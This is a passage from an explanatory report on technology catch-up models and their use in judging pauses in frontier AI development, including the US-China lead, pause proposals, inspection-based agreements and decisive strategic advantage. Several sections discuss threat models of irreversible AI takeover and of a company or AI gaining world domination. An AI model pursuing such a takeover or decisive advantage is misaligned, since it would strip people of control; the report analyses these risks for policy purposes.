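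Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004), in *R&D, Implementation and Stagnation*, add that a country may start too far behind to catch up. They assume that a country needs skills to absorb foreign technology, that countries further behind produce these skills less effectively, and that the skill level required rises as the frontier advances. A country that falls behind therefore finds it increasingly hard to absorb foreign technology.

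They use this to explain the past two centuries. In their account, countries grew in parallel until modern research laboratories arrived and split them into three groups. The most skilled countries adopted the new method and pulled ahead. A middle group kept adapting foreign technology in the old way and eventually grew as fast as the leaders, but from a lower level. In the third group, the ability to learn eroded so far that growth stayed permanently below the leaders'. A country outside the top group has only a "finite window of opportunity" to raise its skills. After that, adopting the leaders' policies and institutions no longer helps.

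The theory fits the history it was built to explain. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes cite figures in which average income in the richest group of countries rose from 3 times that of the poorest group in 1820 to 19 times in 1998. But the same history also fits the view of Robert Lucas, whom they argue against. Lucas held that countries join modern growth one at a time and that the divergence would end when the last had joined.

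The model of Acemoglu and colleagues supports convergence in growth rates: every country ends up growing at the frontier's rate, whatever its starting point. A country can't grow more slowly forever, because adopting technology gets easier without limit as it falls further behind. Weak schools, poor management or insecure property lower a country's technology level relative to the frontier, but not its long-run growth. The size of this effect depends on how quickly adoption gets easier as the country falls behind. If the pace of adoption per unit of effort is inversely proportional to a country's share of the frontier, halving its capacity to absorb technology halves its long-run relative level. If the pace is inversely proportional to the square root of that share, the level falls to a quarter.

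| Model | When the follower matches the leader's growth | What happens to the effect of a follower's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and Phelps, second model | Whenever φ is above zero | Fades |
| Benhabib and Spiegel, logistic | When φ + r is greater than λ | Fades if the condition holds, otherwise lasts |
| Howitt | When it does research | Fades |
| Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes | When it is not too far behind to keep learning | Fades, unless the pause itself puts it too far behind |
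| Acemoglu and colleagues | Always | Fades |

### How quickly countries have caught up

Economists usually measure convergence by regressing countries' growth on their initial income, controlling for differences such as investment and schooling. Barro and Sala-i-Martin's 1995 textbook is a standard reference for these regressions. Howitt gives 2 per cent a year as a frequent estimate of the convergence rate, which means that half of a country's shortfall remains after 35 years. The shortfall is the country's distance from its own long-run path, which may lie well below the leader's, so the regressions are compatible with permanent gaps between countries.

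Diffusion explains only part of the large contrast with the five months in the AI example. Howitt sets the frontier's growth at 2 per cent a year and the rate of innovation at 3.6 per cent. At those rates, with research effort held constant, a technological setback would halve in about 12 years. Income recovers more slowly because a country must build up physical capital as well as technology.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, directly measured the diffusion of 25 major technologies across 139 countries over two centuries. When they plotted the use of a technology such as the telephone against time, the curves for different countries had much the same shape. A country's curve lay further to the right if the technology arrived later, and lower if the country used less of it even after it arrived.

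On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention. Latham-Proença lists the estimates for some recent ones.

| Technology | Average lag after invention | Range from the 10th to the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 6 years | 3 to 9 years |
| Personal computers | 14 years | 11 to 17 years |
| Mobile phones | 14 years | 11 to 19 years |
| All 25 technologies | 42 years | 8 to 82 years |

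For the three recent technologies, only six to eight years separate early adopters from late ones. Over the two centuries, adoption lags have fallen faster in poor countries than in rich ones. But non-Western countries use a technology, on average, about 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones, and this gap is larger for recent inventions than for old ones.

This helps explain why incomes diverged while technology was spreading faster. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew 3.9-fold. When Comin and Mestieri put only the observed patterns of diffusion into their growth model, the ratio grew 2.9-fold, about three quarters as much. Late arrival of technology accounts for a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use accounts for the divergence in the twentieth.

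Comin and Mestieri estimate the lags from the curvature of each diffusion curve, not from recorded arrival dates. The curve is steep just after a technology arrives and then flattens. Anything else that bends the curve could look like a late arrival, and they cannot rule this out. But when they let the curvature differ between countries, the new lags had a correlation of 0.93 with the old ones.

### A late start when growth accelerates

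Latham-Proença's model of catch-up growth after AI applies these findings to the future. In the model, an economy is a long list of tasks, and firms automate each one as soon as a machine costs less than a person. As machines get cheaper, the automated share of tasks rises along an S-curve. In the central scenario, this transition takes 15 years in rich economies and raises their annual growth from 2 to 18 per cent.

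Poor countries go through the same process later. Coefficient Giving illustrates why with a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. The robot saves an employer $15,000 in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but would lose an employer $48,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi's capital, where the worker costs $2,000. The lag is the time machine costs take to fall enough to offset this difference. If machines are a tenth as competitive with labour in a poor country, and their cost halves every three years, the lag is about ten years. Latham-Proença gets the same number from Comin and Mestieri's estimates by adding a few years for low intensity of use to the six to eight years between early and late adopters.

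The ten-year lag leads to the roughly fivefold loss of income already described. The gap widens until year 25, when poor countries receive the full boost and the factor reaches 4.95. This factor compares two possible futures for the same 5.4 billion people, not poor countries with rich ones. The present value of the lost income is about $1.25 quadrillion, more than 11 times what the world now produces in a year.

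The factor of 4.95 is very sensitive to the assumptions. It equals e^(BD), where B is the boost to annual growth and D is the lag in years. A five-year lag would give a factor of 2.2, and a 20-year lag would give 24.5. If AI eventually automated only half the tasks people now do, growth would reach 7.7 per cent and the factor would be 1.8. The 18 per cent growth rate comes from a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines can do everything. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth. At half a point, a ten-year lag would cost poor countries 5 per cent of their income.

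The ratio of Britain's income to Mali's has grown about fivefold since 1800, although the starting figure is rough because Mali has no direct estimate before 1950. By the same formula, a lag of 80 years would produce that change if industrialisation added 2 percentage points to annual growth. If it added 16 points, a lag of ten years would be enough.

But the calculation assumes that the lag stays at ten years while the rewards for catching up multiply. Nelson and Phelps found this feature of the pure delay unrealistic. In their second model, a follower ten years behind a frontier growing at 2 per cent has a φ of 0.09. If the frontier's growth rose permanently to 18 per cent, the lag would shrink from ten years to six. The ratio gap would rise from 1.2 to 3.0, compared with 6.0 under a fixed lag. Learning would cut the factor by which the gap widens by about half, but the gap would still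 widen.

Latham-Proença similarly notes that the faster machine costs fall, the sooner automation becomes worthwhile in poor countries too. A very rapid takeoff in rich countries is therefore hard to reconcile with a very long lag in poor ones. Large rewards might also speed up adoption where the obstacle is a lack of incentive, but they would do less where it is a shortage of electricity, skills or machines.

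Coefficient Giving also considers a future in which poor countries grow faster than rich ones after the takeoff and close the gap. That would require growth to come mainly from ideas, which anyone can copy, rather than from machines, which someone has to buy.

### From countries to AI developers

AI developers depend on both ideas and machines, so the results for countries apply to them only in part. The recovery speeds do not apply at all, because countries need decades to build roads, factories and school systems, while a developer can train a new AI model in months. The φ of 1 in the example is an assumption, chosen to show how the growth model behaves on that shorter timescale.

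A single measurement of the lag is also not enough to calculate φ. If capability doubles every year, one would expect a nine-month lag both from a follower with a φ of 1 and no research of its own, and from a follower that learns nothing and simply started nine months late. Only the first would recover from a pause. To tell them apart, one has to see how the lag changes after something disturbs it.

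Growth models also treat the frontier as a stock of knowledge open to anyone able to use it. In Nelson and Phelps's model, φ depends only on the follower's education, but a leading AI developer can lower its rivals' φ by publishing less, guarding its models against theft or blocking distillation. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on ordinary companies by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates that links rising market concentration to slower diffusion of knowledge from leading firms to the rest. A pause during which the leader also tightened its security could therefore have a more lasting effect than its length would suggest.

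The schooling thresholds are harder to apply to AI developers. The countries that fell behind in Benhabib and Spiegel's data had less than two years of schooling per adult, and no serious AI developer is that short of skilled people. Compute is a more plausible counterpart, because a developer may understand a rival's methods and still be unable to afford the chips to use them. If the cost of training a leading model keeps rising, a developer that loses revenue during a pause could become unable to buy enough compute to compete, much like a country that has missed its chance to catch up. The comparison leaves out the risk that the developer goes out of business, since countries rarely cease to exist.

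Comin and Mestieri's distinction between when a technology arrives and how intensively it is used applies here too. A follower might match the leader's best model within months but have the chips to run only a fraction as many copies. The lag in capability would be short, but the gap in what the two could do with their models would remain large, and copying the leader's ideas faster would not close it.

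Most of these models assume that the frontier grows steadily, in practice at about 2 per cent a year. AI progress may accelerate, which would affect the two kinds of follower differently. Suppose the leader goes from doubling every year to doubling every six months, while φ stays at 1 and the follower has no research of its own. Under Nelson and Phelps's second model, the lag falls from nine months to seven and a half, but the ratio gap rises from 1.7 to 2.4. Under the logistic formula, the follower that had been keeping pace 20 months behind now falls further behind, whether or not anyone has paused, because even at its fastest it doubles only about every eight months.

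## Models of a paused leader and a follower that keeps working

The growth models assume that the leader keeps moving. If the leader stops, a follower that has been learning from it has less and less left to learn. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated that the United States led China by four to eight months. But it estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

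That year is the budget for the Project's pacing proposal, which gives the US government four ways to slow its own companies:

- a temporary pause, for example by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers;
- minimum shares of compute for outside customers (say 70 per cent) and for published safety research (say 25 per cent), which leaves about 5 per cent for improving capabilities;
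- a rule that only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research;
- a cap on the risk each company may run, for example a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

In the Project's worked example, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts, with a 75 per cent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. A risk cap would reduce that risk to around 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again.

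### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, expressed the Project's judgement as equations in *Agreements Have a Clock*. G is the leader's capability minus the follower's. Each month, the follower's own research adds an amount *a* to its capability and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap, so its capability grows by *a* + δG. The diffusion term is the same as in Nelson and Phelps's second model, and the term *a* lets the follower catch up with a halted leader and then overtake it.

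When the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

This reaches zero after

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

T is the catch-up time. If the follower had been keeping pace with the leader before the halt, its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months, which is the time it would need to cover the gap at its original speed. But the follower slows down as the gap closes, because it gains less from diffusion. T is therefore longer than the lag unless the follower learns nothing from the leader, in which case the two are equal.

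In Gan's formula, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, where u = δG₀/a is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts. For a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. Diffusion then accounts for 3.9/4.9, or 80 per cent, of the follower's progress at the halt, and closes about 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month.

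| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Follower's speed | Part of that speed from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% | 30% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% | 45% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% | 67% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% | 100% |

After six months, a follower at constant speed would have caught up, but this one still has 31 per cent of the gap to close and is moving at less than half its original speed. Closing the last 12 per cent takes three months.

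The result is sensitive to the size of the lead. If the catch-up time is held at 12 months, diffusion supplies 94 per cent of the follower's progress with a four-month lead and 58 per cent with an eight-month lead. Through its own research alone, the follower would need 67 months to close the gap in the first case and 19 months in the second. The Project's range of four to eight months therefore includes both a follower that can barely advance by itself and one that produces nearly half of its progress itself.

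### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down still gives the follower new things to learn, but fewer than before. If the leader continues at a steady speed v, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ, where the follower's speed equals the leader's. The follower never overtakes if v is at least a, but if v is lower than a, it eventually does, unless the race ends first.

The next table applies this to the same example. It measures the gap in months of progress at the leader's former pace, so the gap starts at 6.

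| Leader's new speed, % of its old speed | Gap in the long run | Catch-up time in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 12 months |
| 50 | 2.2 | 6.8 months |
| 20.3 (the follower's own research) | Shrinks towards 0 | Shrinks towards 0 |
| 10 | Follower overtakes after 16 months | None |
| 0 | Follower overtakes after 12 months | None |

A leader that permanently halves its speed is never overtaken, but it loses nearly half its catch-up time. If it returned to full speed, the gap would grow back to 6, as in Nelson and Phelps's model.

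So far both speeds have been constant. Gan's full version lets them change over the 18-month takeoff in the Project's example. Compute doubles every six months, and a developer's research speed rises with the square root of the compute it spends on research. Research also speeds up as models improve, so the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start. Capability is measured on an index from 0, when AI can automate coding, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. When fitted to a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, this version implies that diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start.

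In the full version, the follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full-speed pace when both have the same capability. The leader normally spends half its compute on capability research. Because research speed depends on the square root of compute, the leader can match that pace with 0.5 × 0.131², or 0.86 per cent, of its total compute. It could therefore cut its compute for capability research by 98 per cent and still not be overtaken, but it would have almost no margin. If it spends 0.85 per cent, the follower draws level just as the leader finishes, in month 46.9. If it spends 0.5 per cent on capability research and 25 per cent on safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

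Under the minimum shares in the Project's proposal, which leave 5 per cent of compute for capabilities, the leader stays ahead, but its catch-up time falls as low as 4.5 months, compared with 9.9 months with no slowdown. Under the other two rules it falls to 3.9 months when researchers have to use older models, and to 1.5 months when there is a monthly cap on risk. These two rules slow the leader mainly towards the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous. By then the follower is also moving fast and can catch up. In Gan's scenario the cap on risk makes the leader's own AI safer but raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because the follower's AI has no such cap.

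### Slowing the follower

The leader can also gain time by slowing the follower. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security, lengthens the catch-up time in Gan's full version from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by 25 per cent lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Gan treats these last two changes as rough stand-ins for chip restrictions.

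Halving diffusion, which initially supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, delays catch-up by only three months. Diffusion contributes mostly early on, and the follower has to cover the last stretch by its own research however much it learned before. Restricting the follower's own research therefore delays catch-up about as much as restricting diffusion, even though own research supplies only a fifth of initial progress. In the constant-speed example, catch-up takes 16.3 months when diffusion is halved and 16.4 months when own research is halved.

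These figures are based on the assumption that a pause doesn't affect diffusion. The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown could reduce it. American companies can't yet keep out a determined state's spies, so if they race to superhuman AI, China may have it soon afterwards. If they slow their research and hurry to improve security, the United States could end up with a larger lead in superhuman AI, where a lead matters most. This depends on security improving faster than the lead shrinks.

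### What accumulated compute gives back

A second paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), calculates how much lost time a paused developer recovers by continuing to acquire chips. It uses the same takeoff, in which compute doubles every six months.

Suppose a lab pauses for a year at the start and has four times as much compute when it resumes. To do the research it would have done without a pause, it needs the same amount of compute as before, which is now an eighth of its total instead of half. If it uses only that eighth, it reaches every milestone exactly 12 months late. This frees three-eighths of its compute for safety research or customers.

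If the paused lab spends more than an eighth on research, it makes up part of the delay. Gan's equations give these delays for a lab that paused for 12 months at the start.

| When a lab that never paused reaches the milestone | Delay with an eighth of compute on research | Delay with a quarter | Delay with half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Month 6 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.3 |
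| Month 12 | 12 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| Month 18 (end of the takeoff) | 12 | 8.4 | 5.2 |

A lab that returns to its usual half therefore reaches its first new milestone a year late but finishes only 5.2 months late. The delay shrinks because the lab missed the year in which it would have had the least compute, and it can do that year's work faster once it has more chips.

This is compute overhang. The lab recovers part of its loss gradually, as it passes through each level of capability faster than it would have without the pause, whereas the earlier calculation assumed that it recovered this part at once. The difference matters if a rival could do harm with a temporary lead, because the delay is longest just after the restart.

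A lab can also be far behind in capability when it is only a few months behind in time. When the lab that never paused finishes in month 18, the paused lab has covered 23 per cent of the capability index, but it needs only 5.2 more months to cover the rest.

A later pause causes a longer delay. If the same 12-month pause began in month 12, the lab would finish 9.3 months late, because it would miss a year in which it had four times as much compute. A developer that wants to fall behind as little as possible should therefore pause early, not late as in the surgical pause.

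Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab does. A lab that bought fewer chips because of the pause would recover less. However, using all its compute to serve customers, as in the first option of the Project's proposal, would protect its revenue for a while.

### When the follower overtakes but the old leader finishes first

Overhang can reverse the outcome of a one-sided pause. In one of Gan's cases, the leader pauses for 36 months at the start of the takeoff while the follower works at full speed. The follower catches up after 12 months and moves ahead, but the original leader still completes the takeoff first, in month 39.6.

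The leader retakes the lead after the pause because its compute doubles six times while it waits. With 64 times as many chips, its research is eight times as fast at the same level of capability, and it gets through the 18-month takeoff in 3.6 months. Once the follower is ahead, it can no longer learn from the leader, which was its main source of progress, and its own research is slow. By Gan's equations, the follower has covered about a fifth of the capability index when the leader restarts, and the leader passes it before month 38. The follower is ahead for about 26 months.

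Under the same equations, this depends heavily on the follower's compute. Left alone, Gan's follower would finish in month 48, so the leader could wait for nearly 46 months and still finish first. A follower that is also six months behind but has half the leader's compute, enough to keep pace by its own research alone, would finish in month 24. The leader would then have to restart within about 13 months to finish first.

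So a leader that pauses for three years loses first place to one rival but not to the other, though both were six months behind when the pause began. Gan leaves out any self-reinforcing advantage, such as extra revenue that a follower might earn during its 26 months in front and spend on chips. With such an advantage, the old leader might not recover.

### When both pause

If both rivals stop, the gap in capability stays the same, but the catch-up time can still fall. In Gan's model, which includes compute, it falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. It stayed constant in the simple example of two rivals that double every year, but that example ignored compute.

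This is because a follower that breaks the agreement later has more chips when it does. Research capacity doubles each year, so the follower's own research speed, a, is twice as high after one year and four times as high after two. With those values, the constant-speed formula gives 8.2 and 5.1 months, close to the results of the full version.

Gan uses the catch-up time to measure how long the leader has to respond to a breach of the pause. The leader keeps its lead if it detects the breach and restarts before the follower draws level. Suppose the two sides design their inspections to uncover any breach within 10 months. That is soon enough at the start, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A year later the follower needs only 8.6 months, so the same inspections could uncover a breach after the follower has overtaken the leader.

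Gan then asks how long both countries would find the agreement worth keeping. In an illustrative game, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other side does not respond in time, but ends up in the open race if it is caught. With these values, a 32 per cent chance of getting caught in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. But the shorter the response time, the more intensive and expensive the inspections must be to achieve that chance. At Gan's assumed price, their cost exceeds the benefit of the agreement once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

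This date moves a great deal with the assumptions:

- If a leader needs two months to restart after it discovers a breach, the date moves forward to month 10.9.
- If compute doubles every three months, it is also month 10.9.
- If both countries do the same safety research during the pause, which makes restraint more valuable, it is month 25.5.
- If inspections cost half as much, the agreement holds until at least month 31.8.
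- If they cost twice as much, it can't start.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections without any data, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The fall in response time comes from a different part of the model and does not depend on these values. It requires only that compute grows and that the follower does some of its own research.

### Why near equals have less time

Gan compares rivals that are all six months behind when the pause begins. A follower that depends on diffusion catches up with the paused leader more slowly than one with more compute of its own.

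| Follower | Catch-up time at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| No diffusion, half the leader's compute | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No diffusion, equal compute | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The time also shrinks faster for the stronger followers, because compute growth speeds up a follower's own research but not diffusion. After two years, the follower in the first row needs 48 per cent of the time it needed at the start, while the two without diffusion need 28 per cent.

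When rivals have equal capability, one that cheats by secretly advancing takes the lead at once, so Gan asks how long it needs to gain a decisive lead. If a decisive lead is the progress that takes 12 months at the start of the takeoff, the time needed falls from 12 months to 7.0 months after one year of mutual pause and 3.9 months after two years.

### The five-year pause in Plan A

The best-known proposal for a mutual pause is the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. In its announcement, the organization calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement.

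Five years is much longer than the two years for which Gan gives catch-up times. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold over five years, and research would become 32 times as fast. Gan's follower would then need less than a month to catch up, by the constant-speed formula. If compute doubled only once a year, it would need about four months. These times are, if anything, too long for Plan A, because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate coding, while Plan A's begins when AI is already as good as the top human experts and so helps more with research.

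Plan A would also bring the two countries closer in AI capability. One of its principles is to let several companies in several countries reach comparable capabilities, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the Project. Another is to publish frontier research in full. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that an enforced tie would suit China, which is behind. But by Gan's formula, if two equally capable countries had paused for five years while compute doubled every six months, and one then broke the pause, it would gain a decisive lead in about two weeks.

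The plan relies on inspections to catch cheating. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate every existing chip, and put all chips in data centres that both sides can audit. If this worked perfectly, a short response time would matter less, because neither side could start a secret programme of any size.

The Project also recognises the danger of accumulated compute, which it calls "dry tinder", and proposes making the accumulation reversible. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted permission to continue. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would destroy the data centres. In Gan's terms, a cheat would then have only roughly the compute it had when the agreement began,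 and the response time would go back towards its starting value.

Destroying chips does nothing about software. Plan A bans some techniques that would speed up AI development, and *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a country could gain a big advantage almost instantly by using them all at once. The number of companies and countries able to do this would also grow during the 2030s. The pause adds little risk if a fast and fatal takeoff was nearly certain anyway, but if limited compute would otherwise have kept progress slow, the pause could cause the fast takeoff it was meant to prevent.

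One commenter on the Project's announcement would instead restrict the supply of chips heavily and let algorithms improve. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months indefinitely if compute also stopped growing during the pause. But better algorithms have much the same effect as more chips, so the commenter's version would still shorten the catch-up time, though perhaps more slowly.

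The order of events matters too. In August Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he partly regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He also said that serious regulation at home would make a deal more likely. If that regulation were a complete American halt for six months, Gan's follower would be halfway to catching up when the mutual pause began. The response time would then start at six months instead of 12, below the 6.9 months required for the agreement in Gan's example.

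### How much rests on judgement

Gan takes the AI Futures Project's figure of one year for China to catch up, together with the length of the lead, and calculates how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion for both to be true. The calculation therefore does not confirm the one-year figure, and nobody has measured the diffusion share. If catching up took eight months, a six-month lead would imply a diffusion share of about 45 per cent instead of 80.

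The value for the follower's own research may be too low. In the full version it is 13 per cent of the leader's pace, which is what the leader could achieve with 1.7 per cent of its compute. By the estimate quoted earlier, Huawei's total computing capacity in 2026 is 4 per cent of Nvidia's. If Chinese and American developers' compute differed by the same ratio, and they used it equally well, China's own research would run at 20 per cent of the American pace. Gan's comparison of followers suggests that the United States would then stay ahead for between 9 and 12 months after halting. This estimate is rough because the two companies' chips are a poor guide to the compute available to each country's best developer.

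Another assumption is that diffusion stops completely once the follower catches up with the leader. A follower with the same overall capability may still be behind in some skills and keep learning from the leader's models, in which case it would pull further ahead during a long pause than the model predicts. The assumption also means that the leader learns nothing from the follower after falling behind. If the leader could copy the follower, it would recover faster after restarting.

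How diffusion proceeds also depends on the units. In Gan's model, the follower closes a fixed share of the gap on an index that could have been scaled differently. If the index stretched out the highest levels, the same rule would make learning fade at a different rate, and the same lead would imply a different catch-up time.

Some results are more robust. Gan repeated the calculations with a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18 and refitted the model to the same lag and catch-up time. After two years of mutual pause, the catch-up time was 5.8 months, almost the same as before. The speed of the takeoff therefore affects the catch-up time much less than the follower's own research and the growth of compute do.

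The diffusion share would also quickly become apparent if American developers stopped. With a 12-month catch-up time, a follower would slow within six months to 24 per cent of its former speed if it had been four months behind, 45 per cent if it had been six months behind, and 65 per cent if it had been eight months behind. If a follower had not slowed at all by then, its progress would be coming from its own research, and the leader's remaining margin would be much shorter than the Project's estimate.

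## Models in which a temporary lead compounds

Gan's model leaves out the extra revenue, talent and data that a lead may bring. If these speed up the leader's progress, the lead can widen by itself, and a developer that paused for a few months might never catch up.

In the extreme case, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a country, company or AI has a lead in technology and other respects "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Sceptics replied that technology usually advances gradually, which gives rivals time to copy it.

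### Can gradual progress produce a decisive lead?

In a 2019 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a short lead in AI could be enough for domination. He imagined AI transforming the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough for domination during the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough with AI, and he considered leads of that size common. He also thought that one company could keep its discoveries secret for a few months or years more easily than a whole economy could for decades.

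In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later retracted a key step, the assumption that a three-year lead would stay at three years while everyone sped up. If a company has made 100 discoveries that its rivals lack, and the rivals make 33 a year, the company is three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the same 100 discoveries put it less than four months ahead. By Kokotajlo's rule, the lead needed for domination also shrinks, from 30 years to 3, so the company has a tenth of the lead it needs both before and after the speedup.

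The leading company would need 1,000 secret discoveries to stay three years ahead. It might make that many if each company built only on its own work, because the company with more discoveries would also make new ones faster. Its lead in discoveries would then grow while its lead in time stayed constant, as with a fixed delay. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas came from public research, its rivals would speed up almost as much as the leader, and its lead in time would shrink dramatically.

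Kokotajlo wrote that the corrected argument points to nearly the opposite conclusion. He still believed a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes a peaceful route to the same position. Once AI can do all human work, a country can spend its output on more AI labour, which produces more output. Unlike most economists, Davidson expects this to accelerate growth.

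In his simplest formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose two blocs that don't trade or share technology start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and their shares are 86 and 14 per cent.

A country needs more than half of world output for this to work, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and grow as a single larger economy. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could pass half if it leads in AI, and points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

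Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than any other objection. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so most of the new machines would be built and owned there. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. He thinks this effort would most likely extend the chip export controls that the United States and its allies already apply to authoritarian countries.

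A commenter on the LessWrong version of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks the leader would need less help, because spying and leaks happen at human speed and could not keep up with an economy in which AI was making the discoveries. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the rest with a head start of "Years definitely, months maybe", provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

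Davidson also explains how a gap could outlast the growth that created it. If all countries eventually reach the same technological ceiling, followers will match the leader's technology, but they may not match its resources. Suppose a country produces 90 per cent of world output when it becomes possible to harness the sun's energy in space, and it claims 90 per cent of that energy. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the country's share would matter more than all the resources on Earth.

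A single company would have much less time. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI has nine months to turn $1 trillion of machines and buildings into more than the rest of the world's $400 trillion. Its capital would have to double every month. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period after human-level AI, and at that rate the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months. In a later note, he added that faster doubling is more plausible if AI software has already improved itself rapidly.

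### Three gaps that feed each other

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, combines compounding and diffusion in one model. In the model, two economies, a leader and a follower, use AI that can do any human job. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedback makes its lead grow so fast that the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter.

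The model follows three gaps: in the quality of AI technology (x), in how widely each economy deploys it (z), and in hardware (h). Each is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are level, and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. With time in years, and once any initial head start is over, the gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = s₁x + βz

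dz/dt = s₂z + ρx

dh/dt = s₃h + μy

Here y is the income gap. If investment responds quickly to productivity, y = x + z, so a leader with twice the quality and three times the deployment has six times the income.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range that Sytsma tries |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Self-feedback in technology | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| s₂ | Self-feedback in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| s₃ | Self-feedback in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
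| β | How much a lead in deployment speeds up technology, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income speeds up the growth of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Self-feedback is the effect of a gap on its own growth. It is negative if the follower narrows the gap by copying the leader. At −0.14 per year, the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's and the follower's capabilities halves in about five years, so a fourfold lead shrinks to twofold in five years and to 1.4-fold in ten. At zero, the ratio stays constant, as it does between two developers that grow exponentially at the same rate. If self-feedback is positive, being ahead makes the leader pull further ahead.

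### When the gaps grow by themselves

Assume first that there is enough hardware for all the AI that each economy wants to run. Technology and deployment then affect each other, and in the long run both gaps change at the same rate, q. Putting that rate into the first two equations gives (q − s₁)x = βz and (q − s₂)z = ρx. Multiplying them together removes x and z:

(q − s₁)(q − s₂) = βρ

Any lead fades if the larger solution for q is negative and grows if it is positive, which can happen in two ways.

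- Self-feedback in technology is positive. The larger q is then at least s₁, so the gap grows even if deployment and hardware advantages fade. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.
- Both kinds of self-feedback are negative, but βρ is greater than s₁s₂. Each gap would close if left alone, but they widen each other faster than they close. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

Sytsma illustrates the test with invented cases. In the "scaling wall", s₁ and s₂ are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead fades because βρ (0.005) is well below s₁s₂ (0.0625). In the "development flywheel", s₁ and s₂ are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The lead grows at a rate of q = 0.7 because βρ (0.81) is about 20 times s₁s₂ (0.04).

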